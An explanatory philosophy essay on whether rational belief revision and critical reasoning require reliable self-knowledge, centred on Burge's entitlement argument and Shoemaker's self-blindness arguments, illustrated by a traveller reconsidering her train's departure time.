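# Whether Revising Beliefs for Reasons Requires Reliable Self-Knowledge

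## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know about her own mind to revise her beliefs for good reasons. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that one demanding form of belief revision, which he calls critical reasoning, requires well-founded knowledge of one's own beliefs and reasons. Others think she needs less, perhaps only ordinary, fallible self-knowledge, or perhaps none, as long as her beliefs change in response to evidence. The dispute bears on how to describe young children, animals and language models, which can all appear to respond to reasons even though it is unclear how well they understand their own states.

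### A traveller and her timetable

A traveller believes her train leaves at nine, because a printed timetable on the station wall lists a nine o'clock departure.

Suppose she looks up at the departure board, which shows 9:20, and stops believing that the train leaves at nine. Or suppose the board is dark, but another passenger tells her that the timetable is last year's. She now has no good reason to think that the train leaves at nine, but no reason to think that it doesn't. Or suppose she gets no new information. She asks herself why she thinks the train leaves at nine, recalls that she got it from the timetable, wonders how far to trust a printed timetable, and decides to check.

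Her belief about the train is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. If she also believes that she believes the train leaves at nine, or that she believes it because of the timetable, those are second-order beliefs, which concern her own beliefs or reasons. Suppose she caught a nine o'clock train from this platform last month, and her belief actually rests on that memory, so that she would still hold it without the timetable. If she thinks she is relying on the timetable, her second-order belief is false, whatever time the train leaves. In this debate, self-knowledge means knowledge of one's own present beliefs, other attitudes and reasons, not knowledge of one's character. She can know exactly what she believes about the train without knowing that she is an anxious traveller.

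The reading on the board and the news about the timetable each take away her justification for her belief. Epistemologists call such information a defeater, and Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, describes defeat as the loss of justification for believing something in light of new information. The board gives her a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. Kelp's example is a concert-goer, tickets in hand, who hears that the band has cancelled. The news about the timetable is an undercutting defeater, which is evidence that the grounds of the belief do not support it. The belief may still be true, since railways often keep the same times from one year to the next. In Kelp's parallel case, someone looks at a red-looking surface and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but looking at it can no longer show whether it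 is.

A defeater can defeat a belief even when it is misleading. If the board is faulty and the train does leave at nine, the traveller was still right to give up her belief once she had seen the board. Kelp and most other writers on defeat agree on this. These writers agree less about information that a believer never takes in, such as a change to the board that she doesn't see. The traveller's cases avoid this dispute because she registers the news each time.

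When she sees 9:20 on the board, she can drop her old belief without thinking about her beliefs at all. This is an example of reason-responsiveness, which means forming, keeping and dropping beliefs as the reasons for them change, whether or not one thinks about those reasons as reasons. A blow to the head might also rid her of the belief, but that would not be a response to a reason. Hofmann's *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat* marks this difference with an account borrowed from the philosophers Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan. On that account, which does not mention beliefs about reasons, she believes for a good reason, roughly, when her belief is sustained by her competence to revise it if the reason stops being good enough.

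Critical reasoning begins when the traveller asks what her belief rests on. *The Agential Point of View* (Sorgiovanni 2019) quotes Burge's definition of it as reasoning guided by an "appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". "As such" means that she has to identify the timetable as her reason, judge how good a reason it is, and let that judgement guide whether she goes on believing. It is not enough that the timetable in fact supports and sustains her belief. Sorgiovanni notes that all reasoning requires responsiveness to reasons. Critical reasoning adds this reflection, which a traveller could do without and still catch most of her trains.

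### Warrant and error

Warrant is whatever makes a belief epistemically well founded. The traveller has it if she read the timetable carefully in good light. Someone who guessed nine o'clock has none, even if nine is right. *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) sets out Burge's own theory, on which warrant consists in the normal exercise of a reliable competence. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it tends to produce true ones in normal conditions. Reading large digits at arm's length is reliable, but a short-sighted traveller who reads them across a station hall without her glasses is using an unreliable method, even though she will sometimes get the time right.

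Many philosophers doubt that reliability is enough to justify a belief. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, uses the case of Sam, who believes without any reason that he is clairvoyant. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, despite many news reports that place him in Washington. The reports are an official hoax, and Sam's power is real and completely reliable. Even so, Sam seems irrational from his own perspective, and many people hesitate to call his belief justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge likewise holds that no entitlement consists purely in reliability, although every warrant comes from a reliable competence.

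Burge distinguishes two kinds of warrant, justification and entitlement. Justification is warrant by reasons. The traveller has it if she reasons that the timetable lists a train at nine, that railway timetables are usually right, and that her train therefore leaves at nine. Entitlement is warrant that does not consist in having reasons, and the thinker need not be able to understand or state it. The traveller simply sees that the printed figure is a 9 and not a 4. She has no argument for this, and unless she has studied vision she could not explain why she may rely on her eyes. A child who can read numbers has the same entitlement. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, suggests that this distinction prepares the way for most of the book's arguments. It lets Burge avoid the conclusion that small children and animals know nothing because they cannot cite evidence.

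The traveller can have a justified belief about the train, in Burge's sense, without having any beliefs about herself. In 1993 Burge wrote that justifications involve reasons that people "have and have access to", which can sound as if a justified thinker must be able to inspect her reasons. Graham and Pedersen distinguish three grades of access and report that Burge meant the weakest, on which she need only be able to think the reason consciously. On the middle grade, she can represent her own states, as in "I have the belief that the timetable lists a nine o'clock train", and argue from them. On the most demanding, she can assess how good her reasons are. Graham and Pedersen add that Burge has since changed his formulation substantially. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a footnote in which he states that his notion of having a reason "does not require reflection or understanding".

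A brute error is a mistake that someone makes even though her capacities are working and she is using them properly. In Begby's example, a well-placed mirror makes an apple behind the viewer appear in front of her, so she forms a false belief about where it is although her eyesight is perfect. Perception is always open to such errors. Burge claims that authoritative self-knowledge, the kind that critical reasoning draws on, is immune to them, so that a thinker can be wrong about her own attitudes only if her capacities malfunction or she misuses them. This is much easier to accept for "I believe that the train leaves at nine" than for "I believe it because of the timetable", since the traveller with the memory of last month's train was wrong about the latter without any obvious lapse.

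### Which activity, and how much self-knowledge

The claim that revising beliefs for reasons requires self-knowledge raises two questions, and discussions often shift from one to the other. The question of scope is whether all revision for reasons requires self-knowledge, including the glance at the departure board, or only critical reasoning does. The question of strength is what exactly the activity requires. It might require only a capacity for second-order belief, so that the traveller must be able to think "I believe that the train leaves at nine". It might require second-order beliefs that are reliably true, however she forms them. Or it might require a special warrant for those beliefs, one that does not come from observing herself.

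John McDowell takes the wide view on scope. As Hofmann presents him, a rational animal must respond to reasons as reasons, so it must be able to step back from an inclination and ask whether there is sufficient reason for it, though it need not always do so. The traveller at the board therefore qualifies, because she could have paused over her belief even though she never did. A small child who drops a belief on equally good evidence, but who cannot yet raise the question, does not qualify. Matthew Boyle also takes rationality to be essentially reflective. He and McDowell share the view called reflectivism, that rational belief requires the capacity to think about one's reasons as reasons. Hofmann rejects it in favour of two levels of rationality, one with reflection and one without. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey 2025) describes the same divide, between accounts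 on which a rational believer must be in a position to identify and assess her reasons and accounts on which she can respond to evidence without being able to do so. Hilary Kornblith holds that responsiveness to reasons is enough. Burge gives self-knowledge great importance, but he agrees with Hofmann and Kornblith here, since he allows that thinkers can have reasons they cannot reflect on.

Philosophers divide differently over how strong the required self-knowledge must be. Sydney Shoemaker argued that no rational creature with the relevant concepts could be "self-blind", that is, incapable of knowing its own mental states. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, points out that this leaves open what such knowledge rests on. David Armstrong, who thought that people know their minds through a self-scanning process in the brain, agreed that purposeful thinking requires some means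 of becoming aware of one's current mental state. He could add that the process only has to be generally reliable. Burge and Richard Moran require an entitlement or right that comes from being a rational agent, and no scanning process could supply that. Gertler replies that empirical self-knowledge is good enough for critical reasoning, provided that the thinker's reasons act on her beliefs directly.

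| | A capacity for second-order belief | Reliably true second-order beliefs | A special, non-observational warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any revision for reasons** | McDowell: a rational thinker must be able to ask whether her reasons are sufficient. Shoemaker: a rational creature with the concepts must be capable of knowing its own mind. | Armstrong: purposeful thinking needs a generally reliable inner scanner. | Boyle: rationality is reflective in its essence, and self-knowledge derives from rational agency. |
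| **Only critical reasoning** | Hofmann: reflection takes beliefs about one's own beliefs, from any source, even testimony. | Gertler: empirical self-knowledge will do if reasons act on beliefs directly. | Burge: critical reasoning needs an entitlement that observation cannot give. Moran: a deliberating agent has a right to say what she believes by considering the facts. |

Some of these placements are rough. Shoemaker wrote of a capacity for knowledge, which is more than a capacity for belief. Moran mainly discusses avowal, the act of stating a belief and committing oneself to it, rather than critical reasoning under that name. Boyle's placement is based on Hofmann's description of his view of rationality and Gertler's description of his view of self-knowledge. Kornblith has no entry because his main claim concerns the upper row, which he, Hofmann and Burge all think should be empty.

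The claims become more demanding from left to right, since a special warrant of Burge's kind includes reliability, and nobody has reliably true second-order beliefs without the capacity to form them. They also become more demanding from bottom to top, because whatever all revision for reasons requires, critical reasoning requires too. An argument for the weakest claim, at the bottom left, therefore does not by itself support the strongest, at the top right. A child who revised her beliefs for good reasons before she had the concept of belief would count against every claim in the upper row, but not those in the lower row. An adult who reasoned critically and well, but was often wrong about what her beliefs were based on, would count against the claims in the middle and right-hand columns, but not those in the left.

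### How the question arose

The debate began with a theory about what determines the content of a thought, rather than with belief revision. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, and then Burge, argued that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. Burge calls this view anti-individualism, and others call it externalism. The best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth can be alike inside and still think about different liquids when each uses the word "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) adds a more everyday example. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between American and British English, so an American and a Briton who cannot tell the leaves apart may be thinking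 of different plants when they use the same word.

If a person's surroundings help determine what she thinks, it seems that she would have to investigate them to find out what she is thinking. To make this worry precise, Boghossian imagined a man who is moved back and forth between the two planets without noticing, staying long enough each time to pick up the local concepts. If asked whether he had recently had thoughts with a different but similar concept, he would wrongly say no. Boghossian then considered how people might know their own thoughts. Inference leads to a regress, because to infer that she has one belief, a person must already know that she has another. Inner observation cannot reveal how a thought is related to the outside world. The remaining option is that people know their thoughts on the basis of nothing, which he also found hard to defend. He called the result a paradox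 and did not recommend concluding that people fail to know their own minds.

Burge had already offered a reply in 1988. Anyone who judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" thereby thinks that water is wet, which makes the judgement true. And because the judgement contains the thought it is about, the same surroundings fix the content of both, which rules out a brute error. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, this works only for thoughts one is having at that moment, and "thinking" here need not mean believing. The traveller has believed since breakfast that her train leaves at nine, and judging that she believes it does not make it so. Burge needed another source of warrant for judgements like hers, and in "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996) he looked for it in the role they play in critical reasoning.

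## Burge's case that critical reasoning requires warranted self-knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Burge's self-verifying judgements into two kinds. Pure cogito cases, named after Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", are true merely because someone thinks them. "I am thinking that water is wet" is one example. Impure cases also involve a commitment. Borgoni, in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, gives the example "I hereby intend to go to the opera tonight". A person could say those words to herself without deciding to go, so the judgement can be false. Normally, though, she forms the intention by thinking it.

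Neither kind helps the traveller much when she reviews her belief about the train, since neither tells her whether she got it from the timetable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the same worry, that self-verifying judgements may count as knowledge and still tell a thinker too little about her reasons for her to avoid simple logical errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* also questions whether they count as knowledge, because a judgement that cannot be false may still lack warrant. For example, a pupil who merely guesses that 17 times 13 is 221 doesn't know it, even though it could not have been false.

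### The argument from critical reasoning

Sorgiovanni describes Burge's argument in "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" as transcendental, meaning it starts from something people do and works back to what must be true for them to be able to do it.

1. People are subject to norms for reviewing their own attitudes. Someone who finds that one of her beliefs rests on bad grounds, for example, ought to drop it or look for better grounds.
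2. Meeting these norms takes judgements about one's own attitudes and one's reasons for them.
3. If a person had no warrant for those judgements, her review could add nothing to the rationality of her reasoning.
4. But people do reason critically, and their reviews do add something, namely a degree of rational control over how they reason.
5. So people have a warrant for the judgements about themselves that critical reasoning requires.

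The argument depends mostly on the claim that an unwarranted review adds nothing. Suppose the traveller has no idea what her belief about the train rests on, and guesses at random that it rests on a remark of her sister's. Her sister often gets times wrong, so the traveller drops the belief. That would be sensible if she had guessed correctly, but the belief came from a good timetable, so she has abandoned it because of a fault in something it never rested on. She would have done better by guessing the timetable, but only through luck, and a review that helps only through luck doesn't make her a more reasonable thinker. Burge adds, in a passage quoted in Byrd's *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, that the judgements must be "normally true".

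The warrant in the conclusion is an entitlement, so the traveller need not have an argument for "I believe that the train leaves at nine". On Gertler's reading, this kind of entitlement requires both that the judgement be reliable and that the thinker be permitted to rely on it. Gertler derives the permission from an obligation. A rational agent ought to keep her beliefs in line with her evidence. Nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do, and the agent can meet this obligation only by relying on what she takes herself to believe.

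Byrd, a cognitive scientist, doubts that reviewing one's reasons adds what Burge thinks it does. He points out that people often feel in control of their reasoning while reasoning badly, for instance about politics. He also cites the psychologists Stanovich and Evans, who hold that reflective reasoning helps some people in some domains but is not more rational in general. Burge's argument requires only that reflection sometimes contributes something unreflective revision could not, so it can survive even if reflection does not usually improve people's beliefs. Byrd's own post looks like an example of such a contribution, since in it he asks what his disagreement with Burge rests on and whether it matters. Evidence could still count against Burge's premise that people reason critically. If people's verdicts on their reasons turned out never to affect their beliefs, and were only a commentary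 after the fact, nobody would reason critically in his sense.

The argument also proves less than Burge wants. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, points out that it shows only that judgements about oneself must be warranted, not that their role in critical reasoning is what warrants them. The five steps are compatible with the warrant coming from a reliable scanner in the brain of the kind Armstrong proposed. Burge rejects that possibility, but he needs a further argument to exclude it.

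### Reviewing one's own beliefs and someone else's

That further argument is against the view that all self-knowledge is observational. On this view, a person learns what she believes by sensing or remembering what goes on inside her, by watching her own behaviour, or by listening to what others say about it. Burge can allow that people sometimes learn about themselves in these ways. For example, a man may learn from his own sarcasm that he resents his brother. But Burge denies that all self-knowledge is acquired this way.

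Burge distinguishes two points of view. A thinker evaluates a belief from the reviewing point of view. The reviewed point of view contains the belief, along with the assumptions and reasons that support it.

Suppose the traveller reviews a fellow passenger's belief. He has told her that he expects the train at nine, and she saw him reading a timetable that she knows is last year's. She reasonably concludes that he ought to give up his belief or find new grounds for it. But he based the belief on a phone call to the station an hour ago. From his point of view, nothing is wrong with it, and her verdict, though reasonable, gives him no reason to change it. If he had relied on the timetable, her verdict would have been right for him, but only because her belief about him happened to be true.

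Burge thinks that if a person reasonably concludes that her own belief about the train rests entirely on an out-of-date timetable, it normally follows at once that she has a reason, within the point of view that includes the belief, to drop it or look for new grounds. Burge calls this an "immediate rationally necessary connection" between the two points of view, and Sorgiovanni calls it normative directness. The reason is prima facie, so other considerations can outweigh it. Sorgiovanni thinks normative directness follows from a norm of critical reasoning, roughly that if you reasonably judge it unreasonable for you to believe something, then other things being equal you ought not to believe it. No such norm connects your judgement about Jones with what Jones ought to believe.

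If all self-knowledge were observational, the traveller would relate to her own beliefs as she does to her fellow passenger's. However careful she was, she could be reasonable but wrong about what she believed or why. Her verdict would bear on her actual belief only if she had observed herself correctly, so it would always lack the normative directness that Burge considers part of what critical reasoning is. Since people do reason critically, he concludes that some of their self-knowledge must have a source other than observation.

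Burge holds that nobody could be a critical reasoner while assessing only other people's reasoning. This is his answer to the objection that critical reasoning can do without normative directness because the traveller was reasoning critically about her fellow passenger. In judging him, she committed herself to the view that last year's timetable is poor evidence about this year's trains. She would not be reasoning critically, though she would be a sort of critic, if she had no inclination to hold her own commitments to the standards she applied to his.

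Burge's example of a juror, retold by Gertler, is meant to show what reasoning looks like when the direct connection is missing. The juror believes that the defendant is guilty. He goes over the evidence, realises that it is very weak, and accepts that he has reason to suspend his belief, but still holds it. He now has to work out how to get rid of it, as he might with a nail-biting habit. According to Burge, this is not critical reasoning. A critical reasoner never has to ask how to make her reasons effective, because her belief belongs to the same point of view as her verdict on it. On this diagnosis, the juror knows his belief only as an observer would.

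The case shows that a thinker can lose rational control of a belief. It is less clear that the way he knows about the belief causes this, since he might know directly that he thinks the defendant guilty and still be unable to change his mind. His verdict also seems to give him a reason to drop the belief, which is why he looks irrational for keeping it. But that reason doesn't have its normal effect, and Gertler and Sorgiovanni disagree about whether the reason or its effect matters to Burge's argument.

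### Why Burge rules out brute error

In a 1988 passage that Larkin quotes, Burge explains why perception is open to brute error. The nature of a physical object does not depend on how anyone perceives it, and a perceiver's causal relations to it are contingent. In sufficiently unlucky circumstances, she will therefore get things wrong, whatever state her mind is in.

Suppose that judgements about oneself were open to brute error too. The traveller could then review her belief with all her capacities working properly, conclude that it rests on the useless timetable, and be mistaken. Her conclusion would be reasonable, but it would give her no reason to change the belief she actually has, which rests on something else. Even when she was right, her conclusion would bear on her belief only given the extra premise that her introspection was reliable on this occasion, so the connection between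 the two would no longer be immediate. Larkin takes this to be Burge's point. Sorgiovanni gives a related explanation based on the unity of the thinker. If a reviewer could be reasonable yet wrong about the beliefs under review, she would essentially be in the position of a second person, whose verdict does not automatically give anyone else a reason.

Burge's own theory of perception suggests an objection to this. When the traveller sees 9:20 on the departure board, she may believe it without any premise about the reliability of her eyes, even though they can mislead her. It isn't obvious why a verdict about herself should need an extra premise merely because it could be mistaken. Burge can answer that a misleading board still gives her a reason to change her mind about the train, whereas a verdict on a belief she doesn't hold, or holds on other grounds, doesn't apply to anything in the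 outlook she is reviewing. That seems right, but it shows only that mistaken verdicts don't apply to the outlook under review. To conclude that a thinker whose capacities are working well never makes such mistakes, Burge needs the stronger claim that, necessarily, whenever someone reasonably reviews her own beliefs, her verdicts apply to them. A critic who thinks that they only usually do can accept everything he says about the fellow passenger.

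### Two things Burge does not claim

Immunity to brute error is weaker than infallibility. Burge treats only the pure cogito cases as infallible. In other cases, he allows for errors due to malfunction or misuse, where misuse includes carelessness and irrationality. Suppose the traveller is embarrassed to be relying on a memory of last month's train, so she tells herself that she is relying on the timetable. Her judgement is wrong, but it was never warranted, because she misused her capacity for self-knowledge.

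The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls authoritative self-knowledge "warrant factive", meaning that if a judgement of this kind is warranted, it is true. Perception is not warrant factive, since a viewer fooled by a mirror can have a warranted belief that is false.

This makes Burge's position compatible with a good deal of error, perhaps too much. If the only sign of malfunction or misuse is that the thinker got her own mind wrong, then no discovery about how often people make such mistakes could count against the immunity, and the claim that we have it would be largely uninformative. Burge needs a standard for when self-knowledge is working properly that involves more than getting the right answer. His 2011 account can be read as an attempt to provide one.

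According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that some animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs, and he does not claim that young children lack reasons either. In a 2018 article, he disputed some psychologists' claim that animals and infants attribute mental states to others, arguing that explanations in terms of actions and their targets fit the same findings. For Burge, then, a creature with no thoughts about thoughts could still have reasons for its beliefs, but it could not reason critically.

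### Reasons and the concept "I"

In 1996 Burge mostly assumed that verdicts on one's own beliefs apply immediately. In "Reason and the First Person" (1998) he tried to explain why they do by considering Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's eighteenth-century objection to Descartes. Descartes inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking. Lichtenberg thought that this went too far, since one might know that thinking is going on without being entitled to add that someone is doing it. He regarded the word "I" as a practical convenience.

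Burge replied that nobody can fully understand reasoning without the concept "I". He argued that all reasons are "reasons-to". They bear on what to believe or do, so having a reason is more than seeing that one proposition follows from another. Someone who could evaluate reasoning but didn't realize that a bad evaluation calls for a change of mind would only partly understand what a reason is. The need to change one's mind must sometimes apply without further deliberation. If every evaluation had to wait for another on whether to act on it, reasoning would never end in a change of belief.

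A thinker's verdict on an attitude can bear immediately on whether to keep it only if the attitude is her own. Suppose the traveller finds a questionnaire on a bench, on which someone has written that the train leaves at nine, giving the timetable as the reason. She knows about the timetable and judges the belief badly supported. She filled in the form herself that morning, but until she realises this, she treats her verdict as one on a stranger's belief. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Knowing Our Own Minds*, explain that for Burge the concept "I" both picks out the person making the appraisal and marks the appraised attitudes as hers, so that the appraisal immediately bears on whether to keep them.

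In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Marcus thinks that Burge gets the order of explanation wrong. As Marcus reads him, Burge distinguishes my beliefs from yours by my disposition to respond to mine with a certain immediacy, although this disposition may not show when my mind is fragmented, as in self-deception. Marcus replies that I have this disposition because my beliefs already belong together in one mind, and that they belong together because I am conscious of them as mine. If he is right, reasoning requires self-consciousness at a more basic level than Burge supposed, since even an ordinary inference from two premises requires the thinker to attribute both to herself. Marcus's conclusion covers much more of human thought than Burge's argument, which concerned critical reasoning.

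### Whether the role explains the entitlement

Christopher Peacocke had already raised a question about explanatory order in 1996, in a paper printed directly after Burge's. He asked whether people are entitled to their judgements about their own attitudes because those judgements play a role in critical reasoning, or whether the judgements can play that role because people are already entitled to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a Euthyphro dilemma, after the dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

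The second answer is more natural in similar cases. A station clock helps passengers catch their trains because it is accurate, but its usefulness does not make it accurate. If self-knowledge is like the clock, the fact that people reason critically is good evidence that they are entitled to judge what they believe, but it is not the source of that entitlement.

Peacocke looked for the source in what he called conceptual redeployment, in which a judgement about a belief uses the same concepts as the belief itself. Burge relied on a similar idea in his 1988 reply and again in 1998. By itself, redeployment explains why the traveller gets the content of her belief right, but not how she knows that she believes it rather than merely hopes it is true. Peacocke addressed this in his chapter for *Knowing Our Own Minds*, where, as Wright and colleagues summarise it, he argued that a conscious belief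 can itself give the thinker a reason to judge that she has it, without any inference or inner observation.

Larkin attacks the first answer, that the role creates the entitlement. He thinks Burge must be relying on the general principle that if a belief is necessary for someone to be a critical reasoner, that necessity warrants her in holding it. Larkin then imagines a woman who judges that she believes there is a table in front of her, and uses this judgement in reviewing her beliefs. Given Burge's immunity claim, and provided that she is thinking properly, the judgement can play its part only if it is true, so she must actually believe that there is a table in front of her. That belief is therefore also necessary for her critical reasoning, and by the principle she is warranted in holding it, whatever she sees. But nobody can get a warrant for such a belief in this way.

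The principle does look too generous. The woman must have the belief about the table in order to review it, even if she ends up giving it up, but the belief need not be well founded. Her judgement that she has the belief, however, must be reasonable, or the review would be pointless. Burge could therefore restrict the principle to judgements that must be reasonable for the review to be reasonable. This blocks the conclusion about the table, but it returns him to the claim that judgements about oneself must be warranted without explaining where their warrant comes from, which was what Peacocke wanted to know.

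Burge's fullest account is in three lectures called "Self and Self-Understanding", which he gave in 2007 and published in 2011. According to Richardson's *Self-Understanding in the Face of Divine Thought Insertion*, their central claim is that what people know about their own mental states in moral or critical reasoning is immune to brute error. Including morality widens the original argument, since Burge now holds that people also could not be subject to moral norms without authoritative self-knowledge. He also changes his explanation of what entitles people to judgements about their attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge makes clear in the lectures that the role of these judgements in critical reasoning is only part of the entitlement, and that another part comes from the capacities that produce them.

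Burge calls these capacities preservational powers. One is purely preservative memory. Suppose the traveller infers from the timetable that her train leaves at nine. To draw this conclusion, she must still have available her first step, about what the timetable lists. Her memory keeps that thought in place, along with her attitude to it and whatever warrant it had, so that she can go on using it. She need not look back at the thought the way she might call up a picture of the timetable on the wall. Burge argues that nobody could reason over time without such memory. Another power, which he calls betokening understanding, is a thinker's understanding of a particular instance of a thought, such as the one she is having now.

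Unlike perception, these powers are not open to brute error, which is error without malfunction or misuse. Eyes can work perfectly and still mislead, because the things we see lie outside us and a mirror may be in the way. Preservative memory doesn't have to locate anything, and if a thought changes while memory is holding it, memory has failed. A thinker who uses such powers to judge what she believes can still go wrong, but only if something in her has malfunctioned or she has misused it. This gives Burge at least the beginnings of a standard for proper working that doesn't just consist in getting the right answer, because it specifies what the capacity is supposed to do and what would count as failure.

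It also gives Burge a partial answer to Peacocke. He can agree that self-knowledge has its own source in capacities that keep a thinker's attitudes available to her, and still insist that its role in critical reasoning contributes to the entitlement. Gertler's two components suggest that the capacities might make the judgements reliable, while the role makes it permissible to rely on them. Peacocke could still ask why relying on a reliable capacity of the right kind should need any further permission. Burge, though, holds that no entitlement consists in reliability alone, and he proposes the role in critical reasoning as the additional element.

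Burge's account is more convincing for a thinker's knowledge of her beliefs than for her knowledge of her reasons, which critical reasoning needs just as much. In the last lecture he argues that some judgements of the form "this is a reason for that" are also immune to brute error. But the traveller whose belief really rests on last month's journey can judge correctly that the timetable is a good reason to expect a nine o'clock train, and still be wrong that it is her reason. Her memory may have kept the belief perfectly without recording where it came from, in which case it is hard to say what has malfunctioned.

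## The stronger claim that every rational thinker must know her own beliefs

Burge allows that a traveller who glances at the departure board and drops her belief has revised it for a good reason, even if she never thinks about herself. Sydney Shoemaker argued for the stronger view that rational revision of belief depends on self-knowledge, and that no rational thinker with the concept of belief could be "self-blind".

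*Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott 2017) describes a self-blind person as someone who knows what beliefs, desires and intentions are, and who reasons as well as anyone. But she can find out which ones she has only as other people could, by observing what she says and does. Shoemaker compared her to a colour-blind person, who can learn from a book that ripe tomatoes are red. A dog is not self-blind in this sense, because it lacks the concept of belief. Someone who is unaware of a few of her beliefs is not self-blind either, since everybody is unaware of some.

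Shoemaker was arguing against the view that people perceive their own minds much as they perceive trees. Trees can exist where nobody can see them. He thought that if beliefs were just as independent of our ability to know about them, a rational person could have beliefs but lack the inner sense that detects them. Showing that such a person is impossible would therefore refute the perceptual view.

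### Shoemaker's arguments from deliberation

In 1988 Shoemaker gave several reasons for thinking that deliberation requires self-knowledge. In *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, Fricke (2018) distinguishes four arguments and rejects them all.

One argument for the stronger claim is that deliberation is self-critical. A person who deliberates reviews her beliefs and intentions, and Shoemaker thought she must be aware of having them to do so. Fricke replies that the body regulates its own pulse and blood sugar without anyone being aware of them. That comparison doesn't help much, since nobody adjusts her blood sugar for a reason. His other example is better: someone planning a walk notices that it has started to hail and decides to stay in. She has changed her mind for a good reason, but she need only have thought about the weather. Cats and dogs seem able to do something similar, and few people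 credit them with self-knowledge.

Shoemaker later conceded that some rational revision may happen automatically. He still insisted that in other cases the thinker has to investigate, by running experiments, collecting data or deliberately reasoning towards an answer, and that she needs self-knowledge to do so. Fricke agrees that scientists use second-order knowledge of what they have established and which theories they are considering, but doubts that they need it. He also points out that they keep this knowledge in notes and publications. Knowledge kept this way isn't the direct, first-person knowledge that Shoemaker's argument was meant to establish.

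The fallback is stronger for some investigations than for others. If the traveller walks to the ticket office to ask when her train leaves, she is investigating the train, and the question "Does it really leave at nine?" is enough to prompt her to go. If she wants to find out why she expected a nine o'clock train, she has to think about her belief. But then she is reasoning critically, and Shoemaker's claim about her is close to Burge's.

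Shoemaker's next argument concerns inconsistency. Suppose the traveller believes that her train leaves at 9:00 (P), and that if it leaves at 9:00, it will be at the platform by 8:55 (if P then Q). At 8:57 she sees that the platform is empty (not-Q). These three propositions cannot all be true. Shoemaker argued that to see that she has a problem, she must be aware both of this inconsistency and that she believes all three propositions, or is disposed to believe them, or has some reason to.

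Fricke suspects a fallacy here. The inconsistency is a problem for the traveller only if she believes the propositions, but it doesn't follow that she must know she believes them to recognise the problem. Similarly, a figure is a circle only if all its points are equally far from its centre, yet a child can recognise a circle without knowing this. Fricke suggests that the traveller need only notice that there are good reasons to accept each proposition and that they can't all be true. Shoemaker's wording nearly allows this, since he counts being aware of some reason to believe the propositions as enough. Fricke's alternative doesn't require the traveller to have beliefs about her own beliefs, but it still requires her to think about reasons, which she didn't need to do when she glanced at the board.

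Shoemaker also argued that a person who had no idea what she believed could not suspect that any particular belief was wrong. If she noticed that the propositions she believed were inconsistent, she would have to conclude, absurdly, that the facts were inconsistent. Fricke thinks this proves too much. A dog that hears the food bag rustle, expects food and gets none presumably doesn't conclude that reality is contradictory, and it can lose its expectation without knowing that it had one. Similarly, someone who finds that the key isn't in the drawer usually just stops believing that it is. She may then infer that she had a false belief, but she doesn't have to.

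In both of Fricke's examples, the thinker immediately stops holding the old belief. Shoemaker's argument is more plausible when three conflicting propositions all still seem true to the traveller. Even then, she can avoid the absurd conclusion by thinking that at least one of them must be false. That thought is about the timetable, the railway's usual practice and the platform, and she can start checking the propositions one by one.

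The last of the four arguments is about agency. Shoemaker thought that without self-knowledge, a deliberator would be only the battleground on which her beliefs and inclinations fought, and deliberation would happen in her rather than be something she did. He admitted that he would need further argument to show that agency in deliberation involves self-knowledge. Fricke isn't convinced that the battleground picture is so bad. People can deliberately direct their attention to facts and evidence, but the insight that changes their minds seems to come to them much as a perception does. The traveller can decide to look at the board, but she doesn't also decide to believe the 9:20 she sees on it.

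### Moore's paradox and the self-blind man

Shoemaker's best-known argument uses Moore's paradox, an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, since it often rains without a person knowing it. Yet it would be absurd for anyone to assert it.

Shoemaker imagined a self-blind man called George. George has good evidence that it is raining, but everything he has observed about his own behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it is. Because he is rational, he sees that asserting Moore's sentence would be absurd and avoids it, even though his evidence might seem to make it reasonable. Because he has the concept of belief, he also realises that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it's raining?" whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?". Shoemaker concluded that nothing George said or did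 would reveal that he was self-blind. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Shoemaker then asked how we could be sure that self-blindness wasn't the normal human condition. He thought it better to conclude that self-blindness is impossible.

This looks like behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways. Amy Kind has objected that anyone who rejects behaviourism should accept that two people could behave alike and still differ mentally. Shoemaker had anticipated the charge of behaviourism. He pointed out that humans evolved, and that if George could manage just as well without a faculty of self-knowledge, it would be a mystery why natural selection had given people one.

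Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore’s Paradox*, has some sympathy with this argument, but he denies that George would behave like everyone else. Suppose that George believes it will rain because he has good meteorological evidence, although his behaviour suggests to him that he is undecided. A vendor has only one kind of umbrella left, which opens only if the customer did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George expects it to open, so he may well rent it. Someone with the same belief and ordinary self-knowledge would know that the umbrella would not open for her, so she would not rent it.

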